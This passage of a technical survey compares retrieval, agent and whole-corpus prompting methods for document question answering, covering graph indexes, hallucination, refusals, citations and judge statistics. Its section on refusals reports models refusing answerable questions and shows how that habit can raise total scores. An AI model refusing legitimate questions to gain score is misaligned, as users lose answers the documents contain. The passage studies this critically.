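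Question type also affects the score. At 42,587 documents, BM25 led overall, but the file agent led on four of the ten question types. On questions that ask for a complete set of facts or documents, the file agent scored 56 and BM25 scored 27. BM25 was best or tied for best on five other types. BrowseComp-Plus questions contain several clues in different documents, which suits an agent that can keep searching. But the questions were the same at every collection size, so question type can't explain why the file agent's score fell as the collection grew.

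The wording of the questions probably moves the crossover. On paraphrased questions over the smallest collection, the file agent scored 73.3 and BM25 scored 63.9, a gap of 9.4 points, compared with 5.8 on the original wording in the test above. BM25 depends on the question sharing words with the document, whereas an agent can try other words. Wang and colleagues ran the paraphrased questions only on the two smallest collections, so their results don't show how far the crossover would move.

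Document layout could also affect the score. The company's files are sorted into folders by source, such as e-mail or chat, and 7.7% of them are misfiled or repeat another document with outdated facts. The listing tool shows at most 200 names, so browsing helps little in a folder with many thousands of files. Neither study tested the same documents in a different layout.

### One agent over several indexes

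If the search tool matters this much, an agent's advantage over one-pass retrieval should depend on the index it searches. Wang and colleagues tested one agent harness on the raw files and on three graph indexes. A language model builds a graph index by extracting names and facts from the documents and linking them, so that a search can follow the links. The table gives the agent's score, followed in brackets by the score of each index's own one-pass pipeline on the same questions.

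| Documents | Raw files | HippoRAG 2 | LightRAG | MS-GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 76.2 | 75.2 (66.7) | 70.8 (48.6) | 40.9 (47.4) |
| 2,254 | 81.9 | 75.0 (65.2) | 75.6 (45.7) | 38.7 (45.4) |
| 6,980 | 75.1 | 70.6 (62.2) | – | 36.9 (38.2) |
| 21,614 | 71.2 | 59.6 (56.0) | – | – |
| 42,587 | 64.8 | 54.2 (54.8) | – | – |

The first row uses all 500 questions and the others use 150, so a score can rise from the first row to the second even though the collection grew. Comparisons within each row are still valid.

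The same agent added 22 to 30 points to LightRAG's score and lowered MS-GraphRAG's at every corpus size shown. With HippoRAG 2, the agent's advantage fell from 8.5 points at the smallest size to zero at 42,587 documents. Testing only one of these indexes could therefore have suggested that agents help a lot or that they do harm, depending on which index was used.

The missing scores are due to the resources needed to build the indexes. LightRAG couldn't finish indexing 2,826 documents with the resources available to the study, and the researchers estimate that it would need about 102 billion tokens to index the full collection.

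In *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with six indexes and two untrained agents, Search-o1 and GraphSearch, both using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Search-o1 decides when to search, while GraphSearch splits the question into parts and checks the evidence for each. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the gold answer anywhere.

| Agent and index | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
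|---|---|---|---|
| Search-o1, embeddings | 38.2% | 33.8% | 12.6% |
| Search-o1, HippoRAG 2 | 38.3% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| GraphSearch, embeddings | 58.3% | 38.2% | 13.3% |
| GraphSearch, HippoRAG 2 | 61.2% | 58.6% | 55.1% |

On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, GraphSearch scored nearly 42 points higher with the graph index than with the embedding index. But the embedding index covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while the graph index held only the passages that come with the test questions. Some of the gain must come from searching a much smaller collection, and the study didn't measure how much.

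The five graph indexes shared a pool, so comparing them is fairer. With GraphSearch, their HotpotQA scores ranged from 40.1% to 58.6%, so the choice of index alone could change the score by 18.5 points.

On Natural Questions, the choice of agent affected the score more than the choice of index. GraphSearch scored 18 to 23 points higher than Search-o1 with each of the six indexes, while changing the index moved either agent's score by about 10 points at most. But the scoring rule probably favoured GraphSearch, because its longer answers had more chances to contain the right words. On HotpotQA, GraphSearch with embeddings scored only 6.0 on F1, which penalises superfluous words, and Search-o1 scored 39.1.

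### Deciding when and how to search

An agent also controls steps that a pipeline fixes in advance. Ferrazzi and colleagues tested three of these separately: whether to search, how to word the query, and whether to improve on the first results.

The test of the first decision, whether to search, mixed questions that needed a search with others unrelated to the collection. On finance questions, the agent decided correctly slightly more often than a router that compared each question with labelled examples. On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against Wikipedia, the agent did much worse, with a recall of 49.3%. It must have skipped the search for about half the claims that needed one, because a pipeline that always searches has a recall of 100% in the same table. The paper instead attributes the agent's poor result to searching too often.

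For the other two steps, they scored the ranked results with NDCG@10. The score starts from a sum over the top ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ (2^l − 1) / log(1 + i)

Here i is a result's rank and l is its relevance label, which is 0 for an irrelevant document. NDCG@10 is this sum divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when second and 0.29 when tenth. The table multiplies the scores by 100.

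| Search method | Finance | Grammar forum | Natural Questions | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 45.3 | 45.8 | 43.7 | 66.2 |
| Pipeline always rewrites | 43.5 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 81.1 |
| Agent may rewrite | 43.2 | 44.3 | 51.7 | 83.1 |
| Reranker | 49.0 | 47.0 | – | – |
| Reranker, pipeline always rewrites | 51.0 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Agent may search again | 43.4 | 44.4 | – | – |

To rewrite each question, the pipeline had GPT-4o write a short passage answering it, then searched for documents similar to that passage. Across the four datasets, the agent's rewriting averaged 55.6 and the pipeline's 52.8. Most of the agent's lead came from Natural Questions. On the finance and grammar questions, both kinds of rewriting did worse than searching with the original question.

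In the test of improving the retrieved results, the reranker with rewriting averaged 49.5 and the agent 43.9. These averages cover only the finance and grammar datasets, so they aren't comparable with 55.6 and 52.8. The agent's average on the same two datasets was nearly the same in the rewriting test, which suggests that searching again added almost nothing. The agent searched again in only 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents then stayed the same, so the result reflects how rarely it did so more than how well a second search can work. Ferrazzi and colleagues recommend trying an agent whose search tool includes a reranker.

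Wei and colleagues addressed the same reluctance with their checklist of open sub-questions. Agents with and without the checklist could search for at most 15 rounds. The table sorts each agent's wrong answers to 1,000 MuSiQue questions by cause, for two embedding models.

| Cause of wrong answer | MiniLM, no checklist | MiniLM, checklist | Qwen3, no checklist | Qwen3, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
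| Needed passage never retrieved | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error or answered too early | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Contained the gold answer, but judge rejected it | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

With both embedding models, other errors replaced most of the cases of missing evidence. With Qwen3, cases of missing evidence fell by 109, but wrong answers fell by only five.

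The checklist's benefit with MiniLM is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's main results show the checklist agent with 50.2% accuracy, which means 498 wrong answers, but the failure analysis lists 533. The checklist reduced the number of wrong answers by either 53 or 18, depending on which count is right. It also raised the cost per question from $0.0034 to $0.0064.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy rose from 59.8% with the baseline to 74.3% with the checklist agent according to the judge, but only from 66.7% to 73.0% by exact matching. The checklist agent retrieved about as much text as the baseline, so more retrieved text can't explain the gain. However, it also made extra model calls to create and update the checklist. Testing an agent that made the same number of extra calls to check its answer, without a checklist, would show how much of the gain came from keeping track of the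 open sub-questions.

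## Hallucination, refusal and citation

Some of the checklist agents that Wei and colleagues tested failed by giving up, and others by answering before they had the evidence. An accuracy score counts both as wrong, but the technician would care about the difference, because someone has to look up the torque in the P-40 manual after a refusal but tightens the bolts to the wrong torque after an invented answer.

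### Wrong, unsupported and refused

A wrong answer disagrees with the gold answer. An unsupported answer has no basis in the documents. A refusal states that the documents don't settle the question instead of answering it. Hallucination here means stating as fact something the documents don't support.

An answer can be wrong but seem supported, or correct but unsupported. For example, search might return the row of a torque table that gives the P-60 pump's correct value, 60 newton-metres, without the heading that names the pump.

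| Reply | How the model got it | Correct | Supported by the passages it received | Supported by the 60 manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 newton-metres | Read both manuals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 newton-metres | Read the P-60 row without its heading | No | Apparently | No |
| 45 newton-metres | Guessed, with no torque in its passages | Yes | No | Yes |
| 55 newton-metres | Guessed | No | No | No |
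| "The documents don't say" | Search missed the P-40 manual | Refused | – | – |

A wrong answer can even be supported by a source document. If the company's folder still holds an old P-40 manual that gives 40 newton-metres, a system that repeats this figure has not invented it.

Researchers use "hallucination" for different things. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti study "faithfulness hallucinations", which they define as outputs that the retrieved evidence does not support. In *ALR²* (2024), a model had to copy relevant sentences out of a long text, and the hallucination rate was the share of copied sentences that matched nothing in the text. That rate does not measure whether the final answers were right.

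Refusals are also hard to count consistently. The judge prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts "I don't know", strong expressions of doubt, and replies that point out a flaw in the question as refusals. Banerjee and colleagues counted only replies that began with "Unanswerable".

### Checking support against the whole collection

Many tests check each answer against the text that the model received. This favours retrieval, because an answer faithful to the wrong passage passes.

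Suppose one-pass retrieval misses the needed passage on 20 of 100 questions, refuses to answer eight of them, and answers the other 12 from passages about the wrong machine. A judge that sees only those passages may find support for all 12 answers and report no hallucinations. If whole-corpus prompting gives six wrong torque values, the judge checks them against all 60 manuals and can report all six. Retrieval then appears to hallucinate less, although it gave twice as many wrong answers.

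*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested search agents on questions that had no answer in the collection. Of the answers the agents invented, 65% copied a phrase from an irrelevant retrieved passage. A check that looked only for the answer's words in the retrieved text would have passed those answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agentic retrieval, names passages that are on topic but insufficient as one reason retrieval doesn't eliminate hallucination. It cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33%.

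The same check can also penalise retrieval unfairly. A model that guesses 45 newton-metres without having received the P-40 manual fails the check, but the same guess would pass if all the manuals were in its prompt.

A short answer can mostly be checked against a reliable gold answer. If the manuals establish that the torque is 45 newton-metres, any other figure is unsupported. Longer answers contain statements that the gold answer doesn't cover, and having a judge read 600,000 tokens for each one would be expensive. A tester could instead give the judge the gold evidence, the passages the system cited and the results of a new search for each statement. The judge should get the same kind of material for every arm.

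### How refusals affect the total score

A test with unanswerable questions has five possible outcomes:

| Reply | The documents contain the answer | The documents don't contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the gold answer | Correct | Not possible |
| Gives another answer | Wrong | Wrong, and unsupported |
| Refuses | Missed answer | Correct |

Most total scores add up the two "correct" cells. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, a system that answers a share a of the answerable questions correctly and refuses a share r of the unanswerable ones scores:

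(1 − u)a + u·r

A system that refuses everything therefore scores u. The invented results below show how a less extreme habit of refusing can also win.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 answerable questions: correct | 60 | 52 |
| 80 answerable questions: wrong | 12 | 4 |
| 80 answerable questions: refused | 8 | 24 |
| 20 unanswerable questions: refused | 8 | 18 |
| 20 unanswerable questions: answered | 12 | 2 |
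| Total score | 68 | 70 |

System B finds eight fewer answers but scores two points higher. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and each system behaved as before, System A would score higher, 71.5 to 67.5.

System B also gives fewer wrong answers than System A (6 versus 24). The bottling company may well prefer System B for that reason, but the total score doesn't show the missed answers or the avoided errors.

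### Refusals in the eleven-paper test

This effect appeared in the test by Banerjee and colleagues in which both arms drew on the same eleven papers. Of the first 50 questions, 12 (24%) had no answer in the papers. The table shows how often each model refused with the long prompt and with a plain list of three retrieved paragraphs. The last three totals are calculated from the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

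| Model | Questions | Answerable refused, long prompt | Answerable refused, retrieval | Unanswerable refused, long prompt | Unanswerable refused, retrieval | Total, long prompt | Total, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 15.8% | 31.6% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 13.2% | 23.7% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 13.2% | 31.6% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
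| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 18.4% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 83.3% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 15.8% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 8.7% | 32.7% | 42.0% | 64.0% | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 200 | 6.7% | 33.3% | 36.0% | 66.0% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 200 | 12.0% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 32.0% | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The first five models refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions with retrieval, but only 13% to 18% with the long prompt. When search missed the right paragraph, the model received only irrelevant text, so refusing was reasonable. But the answer was in the eleven papers, so the refusal still failed the user. On the unanswerable questions, the same tendency to refuse raised the models' scores.

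As a result, the long prompt's average lead over the plain list for these five models was 0.15 on the answerable questions but only 0.06 overall. With GPT-5, refusals reversed the ranking when the retrieved paragraphs came with their papers' titles and headings. The long prompt led by about 0.05 on answerable questions, but retrieval led by 0.07 overall.

In Banerjee and colleagues' results, the totals for the long prompt and the plain list are within 0.06 of each other for three of the five models. The gap is 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Opus, although the paper describes it as within 0.06 for every model. In the runs on 200 questions, a quarter of which had no answer, the long prompt led by 0.11 to 0.15 overall.

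The scores for unanswerable questions also need some caution. With the long prompt, GPT-5 refused to answer four of the twelve, but its score of 0.083 equals credit for only one. The judge saw gold answers from up to three annotators, who may have disagreed about whether a question had an answer.

Retrieval made the models more cautious, but there was little sign in the larger runs that it made them better at recognising unanswerable questions. With retrieval, GPT-OSS-120B's refusal rate rose by 24 percentage points on answerable questions and 22 points on unanswerable ones. For GLM-5.2, the increases were 27 and 30 points. Nemotron did worse on both groups, refusing more of the answerable questions and fewer of the unanswerable ones. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to benefit, with increases of 18 and 42 points, but the second figure is based on only 12 questions.

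Better search reduces refusals of answerable questions. When Banerjee and colleagues added paper titles to the index for the full set of papers, these refusals fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the model.

### Whole-text prompting and retrieval on unanswerable questions

The 2025 LaRA benchmark has 608 questions that seem answerable from the text but ask about something it never mentions. The correct reply is to say that the text doesn't mention it. Li and colleagues call this task hallucination detection. The table averages their results for 11 models from 2024, one of which is a compressed copy of another.

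| Text length | Questions | Correctly refused, whole text | Correctly refused, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 tokens | 230 | 71.3% | 81.7% |
| Up to 128,000 tokens | 378 | 49.7% | 72.1% |

Retrieval did better than using the whole text with every model at the longer length and with all but one at the shorter. The gap at the longer length ranged from 7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B to 43 for Mistral Nemo. Strong general ability didn't guarantee a high refusal rate, since even GPT-4o refused only 56.3% of the time with the whole text at that length.

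Li and colleagues suggest that the extra text in a long prompt distracts the model into inventing answers. Retrieval's score also fell by almost ten points on the longer texts, although the model still received only five chunks. A longer text probably contains more passages that resemble an answer, and search retrieves them.

These results don't separate refusals from wrong answers on the questions that do have answers. Some of retrieval's advantage may therefore come from refusing more often in general, as in the eleven-paper test. The questions may also favour retrieval, because GPT-4o wrote them and people checked only a sample. If the text did answer an unchecked question that was meant to have no answer, a model with the whole text would be more likely to find the answer and lose a mark for it.

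Chen and colleagues, who built the Pre-Route router, cite LaRA as one of the benchmarks supporting the view that retrieval suits hallucination-sensitive tasks. More recent evidence for this is weak. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) tested one model, K2-Think-v2, with long prompts, retrieval and a mixture of the two, using 5 to 100 documents and varying the proportion of irrelevant material from zero to 75%. On HotpotQA, the hallucination rate was 10.3% with retrieval and 12.3% with long prompts. On MultiDoc2Dial, it was about 20% to 33% with every method and did not rise or fall steadily as the amount of irrelevant material changed.

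The two-point gap on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance. The study has just over 7,160 answers across 120 configurations. If the answers were split evenly among the three methods and three datasets, each rate would be based on about 800 answers, and the gap would be 16 answers. The margin of error on the difference would be about ±3 points, and larger if the same questions appeared in several configurations.

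The abstract also gives these rates without defining hallucination, so they may count answers unsupported by the model's own context, answers unsupported by the full set of documents, or answers that disagree with the gold answer. Exact-match accuracy was zero in every configuration because the model's replies were wordy. If the hallucination measure also relied on matching words, wordiness could have distorted it too.

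### Agents when the answer is missing

Few studies from 2026 measure how agents behave when the collection has no answer. The three described here compare agents with each other or with one-pass retrieval, so they can't show whether an agent hallucinates less than a model prompted with the whole corpus.

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when nothing relevant exists. *Search Engines Never Say No* tested a tool that instead refused with an explanation. The version reported here is called "oracle", which suggests that the tool was given advance information about which questions had no answer. A real search tool would do worse. The table shows how often the agents refused unanswerable questions.

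| Agents | Ordinary tool | Ordinary tool, prompt tells the agent to refuse | Tool refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

For the first group, the refusing tool also cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The two stronger Claude models almost always answered anyway, and the instruction in the prompt had more effect on them than the tool did. A sixth agent, Search-R1, refused less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions. Its training rewarded exact matches with the gold answer and never rewarded "unknown".

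*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets, then compared two agents. One used a mixed search that always returns related passages. The other, LogicalRAG, searched for required words and phrases, so its searches could return nothing. On average, LogicalRAG refused 82.8% of the questions and hallucinated on 8.3%, while the other agent refused 76.7% and hallucinated on 12.8%.

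This study counted an answer as a hallucination only if it was wrong and the remaining documents did not support it, so the judge's standard did not depend on what each agent had retrieved. It reported correct answers separately, as "gold leaks". About 9% to 10% of replies were neither refusals nor hallucinations, and most of these were presumably gold leaks. A strict definition of support would count a true answer the model remembered from training as a hallucination.

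Much smaller numbers lie behind *Beyond Top-K* (2026), which tested several systems on 46 answerable and five unanswerable questions about a single document.

| System | Unanswerable questions answered (of 5) | Answerable questions refused (of 46) | Failures classed as ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass, embeddings | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| One-pass, BM25 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| READ, the paper's own agent | 2 | 1 | 11 |
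| Plain grep | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Agentic RAG | 0 | 8 | 21 |

Agentic RAG invented no answers to the five unanswerable questions, and *Beyond Top-K* attributes this to a general reluctance to answer. But it also had the most ungrounded failures, and all 21 must have been on answerable questions, so this reluctance did not extend to every question. Plain grep has the better record, since it also invented no answers to the five and made no unnecessary refusals. Five questions are too few to establish a low rate of invented answers, though. A system that invented answers to 45% of unanswerable questions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of inventing none in five.

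An agent can also make mistakes in earlier steps that its final answer doesn't show. *SoK* warns that a false claim in an early step can shape later searches, whose results then seem to support it. For example, an agent that mistook the washer's pump for a P-60 would find a torque value in a real manual, but for the wrong pump, and every search after the first would look successful.

### Scoring the answer together with its evidence

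Banerjee and colleagues asked models to cite the numbered lines behind each answer. In one example, a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, according to line 1,284 of a long book text. The question is which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish made with salted cod. For the joint score, the model must answer "Stuart" and cite line 1,284. A model that guesses the name but cites an unrelated line gets credit only for the answer.

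In this version, the model has to know from training that Brandade contains fish. A second version adds a line with this fact, and the joint score then requires the model to cite both lines. The table shows how often each model cited each line when the text also covered the dish or drink in the question. The last column gives the possible range for the rate of citing both.

| Model | Cited the line about the character | Cited the line about the food or drink | Cited both |
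|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.3–99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% | 93.7–95.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 63.7–78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 80.8% | 48.2–67.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% | 43.3–54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% | 0–20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% | 0–21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% | 0–26.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% | 0–6.5% |

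A missing citation doesn't always mean that the model overlooked something. Sonnet 4.5 may have known what Brandade is and not needed the line.

On the news questions from MultiHop-RAG, the joint score was far below accuracy. The table gives percentages for 50 questions.

| Model | Long prompt, correct | Long prompt, correct and cited | Top 4 chunks, correct | Top 4 chunks, correct and cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
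| GPT-5 | 86 | 28 | 58 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 8 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 28 | 38 | 26 |

Retrieval scores higher than the long prompt with two of the three models once citations count, because of the marking rule. A gold fact that search missed had no line number in the retrieval prompt, so the model didn't have to cite it. With the long prompt, which contained every gold fact, the model had to cite them all. The top four chunks contained every gold fact for only 14% of these questions, so at most 14% of retrieval's answers could have cited complete evidence.

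The rule therefore scored each arm against the context it was given. If every arm were scored against one fixed list of required facts, retrieval with four chunks could score at most 14%. The long prompt would then outscore retrieval when the model was GPT-5 or Gemini, but either could score higher when it was Sonnet.

Asking for citations can also change a model's accuracy. With the long prompt, it raised Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 68% to 82% but lowered Nemotron's from 75.5% to 48.2%. A comparison should therefore ask for citations in every arm or in none. In the book tests, asking for up to three sentences of reasoning along with the citations raised every model's accuracy on two-step questions, by 12.3 points on average.

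### What a correct citation does not prove

A citation can be correct without being the source of the answer. The model may answer from its training data or by guessing, and then find a line that fits. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a citation doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning.

Their marking rule for the news questions also doesn't penalise extra citations. It checks only that the cited lines include the gold lines, so a model that cited every line would get full marks for evidence. With an answer like that, the technician would have to search the citations for the torque.

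The marking can also reject good citations. In an early version of the eleven-paper test, about 44% of the citations in one retrieval format pointed to titles or abstracts. Some of those abstracts contained the answer in other words, but the answer key accepted only body paragraphs. Banerjee and colleagues then told the models not to cite titles or abstracts. News articles can repeat the same facts, so a low joint score on MultiHop-RAG may partly reflect good citations that the key doesn't list.

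Changing the source text can test whether an answer comes from it. The company could edit the P-40's torque from 45 to 52 newton-metres in a test copy of the manual and ask again. If a system still answered 45 while citing the edited line, its answer would not have come from that line.

Banerjee and colleagues ran a test of this kind with long prompts. They inserted lines that contradict common knowledge, such as one saying that black coffee is brewed in whole milk, which would mean that a lactose-intolerant character cannot drink it. Average accuracy fell from 76.2% when the added line was true to 69.2% when it contradicted common knowledge, and the joint score fell from 49.9% to 44.0%.

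GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still mostly gave the answer that followed from the text, though their joint scores fell. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 16 points. GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 79% to 72% and its joint score from 73% to 70%, so most of its correct answers still came with complete citations.

The average gap between accuracy and the joint score was 26.3 points with true lines and 25.2 with false ones, although the paper's abstract describes the gap as widening when the text contradicts what a model knows. The gap widened for some models and narrowed for others, including GLM-5.2.

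## Scoring, statistics and a worked test design

Two systems can give equally good answers and still get different scores, because the scoring method may favor one system's writing style. Even with perfect scoring, a test with too few questions can't distinguish a real difference from chance.

### Exact match and token overlap

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the gold answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the gold answer is "45 newton-metres", then "Tighten them to 45 newton-metres" is scored as wrong. All the systems in *When Context Overwhelms* scored 0.0 on exact match because their replies were wordy, so the measure couldn't rank them.

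The F1 score, which measures shared words, was hardly more useful there. On questions about stories, it averaged 0.048 with long prompts and 0.035 with retrieval, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a gold answer has g words and a reply of L words contains all of them, then:

F1 = 2g / (g + L)

A reply that contains a two-word gold answer scores 0.048 if it is 81 words long and 0.035 if it is 112 words long. Retrieval could therefore have scored lower only because its answers were 31 words longer, even if they were equally correct. Retrieved chunks may lose the continuity of a story, as the paper suggests, but these scores can't establish that.

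Both measures favour the arm that gives the shortest answers. A rule that accepts any reply containing the gold answer favours longer replies, which probably helped GraphSearch in the test of graph indexes because its answers were longer. An agent that describes its searches before answering could score lower on both measures but higher under this rule.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human marks on 1,288 answers from eight models. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best LLM judge. Exact match also reversed some of the judge's rankings. On one dataset, exact match gave Qwen 2 7B 33.7% and Mixtral 8x7B 13.9%, while the judge gave them 61.1% and 81.2%. The human check started with 200 questions, but 39 turned out to have a wrong gold answer.

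### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the options contain clues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. Before that training, the same model scored 23% from the options alone, so a model without it may use only some of these clues.

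Guessing also narrows the gap between arms. If an arm can work out the answer to a share a of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores a + (1 − a)/4 on average, so an eight-point gap in a shrinks to six points in the score. The options can also help a search. If the torque question listed 45 newton-metres as an option, a query that included the options could match the P-40's torque table.

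Chandak and colleagues recommend letting the model write its own answer and having a second model compare it with the gold answer. They tested this on hard maths problems, where software could establish which answers were right, and scored each method's agreement with the software on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the gold answer. DeepSeek V3, about 400 times larger, scored 0.72 without the gold answer and 0.98 with it.

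### How LLM judges get it wrong

An LLM judge can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Let q₁ be the share of correct answers it passes and q₀ the share of wrong answers it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a system with true accuracy θ will on average get the score:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

These errors can be larger than the differences between methods. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human markers on answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%, so it marked 62.1% correct while people marked 72.0% correct. That 9.9-point gap is larger than whole-corpus prompting's 7.7-point lead on the machine manuals.

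Other judges are too generous, so a tester can't assume which way the error goes. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 gave the answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. *The RAT* (2026) also found that its judge, GPT-4o mini, passed many wrong answers.

If a judge is equally reliable on every arm, its errors shrink the gap between two arms on average but don't reverse it. The expected gap is the true gap multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1, where q₁ is the share of correct answers the judge marks correct and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. In the legal test this multiplier was about 0.82, so a true ten-point gap would appear as about eight points.

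Judge errors are more dangerous when their rates differ between the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower and another 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers, where the factor was only 0.09 and 0.18. A judge given the gold answer should rarely do that badly, so errors in a document test will probably be smaller.

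But the arms in such a test do write differently, so the judge's errors can give equally accurate arms different scores. Suppose two arms are both 80% accurate and the judge passes every correct answer. If it also passes 5% of one arm's wrong answers and 25% of the other's, perhaps because the second arm's longer answers mention more figures, the arms score 81% and 85%.

Solving the formula above for θ gives a correction:

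θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The tester needs human marks to estimate q₀ and q₁, and should estimate them separately for each arm. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, about 200 human-marked answers are enough to make the 95% interval for a system's accuracy less than ten points wide.

Judges can also fail to return a verdict. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human markers on 95% to 96% of 100 answers, but it returned a blank verdict for 5% of the 6,920 answers in the full test. The study counted those answers as wrong. If most of the blanks fell on one arm, that arm would lose several points. Running the judge again on those answers is safer.

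### Checking a judge against people

The judge should see only the question, the gold answer and the final answer. Before marking, the tester should shuffle the answers from all arms together and remove anything that shows which arm produced them, such as "according to the retrieved passages" or a list of searches.

The people who check the judge should also grade answers without knowing which arm produced them or what the judge decided. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), annotators saw each verdict before deciding whether it was right. They agreed with 95.8% of the verdicts in one full run, but people may accept a verdict they would not have reached themselves.

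*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports a more thorough check. People marked 2,500 answers, 250 from each of ten models, and two other judges then marked all 16,800 answers in the study. The main judge was also one of the ten models, but the check found no significant bias towards its own answers. Hamilton and colleagues report no human check of GPT-5 Pro's marks on the machine manuals.

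Human markers can concentrate on the questions where two arms got different marks, because only those affect the gap between them. On the machine manuals, the marks for whole-corpus prompting and semantic retrieval differed in 79 cases, so they would need to read 158 answers. They should also mark a random sample of the other cases, because the judge may have wrongly given both answers the same mark.

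### Comparing two arms question by question

Since both arms answer the same questions, a tester can compare them on each one. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't show which arm is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If one arm alone was right on b questions and the other alone on c, equally good arms should split these about evenly. The test statistic grows as the split becomes less even:

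χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

On the machine manuals, whole-corpus prompting was right and semantic retrieval wrong in 52 cases, and the reverse was true in 27. The test statistic is (52 − 27)² / 79 = 7.9. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The 95% interval for whole-corpus prompting's 7.7-point lead runs from 2.4 to 13.0 points.

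The calculation assumes 324 independent cases, but Hamilton and colleagues asked two models the same 162 questions. The search probably gave both models much the same passages for each question, so if it missed the evidence, both were likely to fail.

In the extreme case, where the second model's results exactly repeat the first's, the effective counts would be 26 and 13.5, the statistic would fall to about 4.0, and p would rise to 0.047. The correct p probably lies between 0.005 and 0.05. The result still favours whole-corpus prompting, but less strongly than the published p suggests.

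Testing each model separately avoids the problem. Whole-corpus prompting led by 14 questions on GPT-5.4 mini and by 11 on nano. The paper doesn't divide the 79 cases by model, but if they split evenly, p would be about 0.03 for mini and 0.08 for nano.

Another solution is to average the two models' results on each question before comparing the arms. Each question then has one difference d between −1 and 1. With n questions and a standard deviation s among the differences, the 95% interval is:

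average d ± 1.96 × s / √n

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends working with differences on each question in this way and grouping related questions when calculating the interval. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, grouping tripled the standard error for a model's score. The machine-manual questions cover only three machines, so even a large number of questions would be weak evidence about manuals for other machines.

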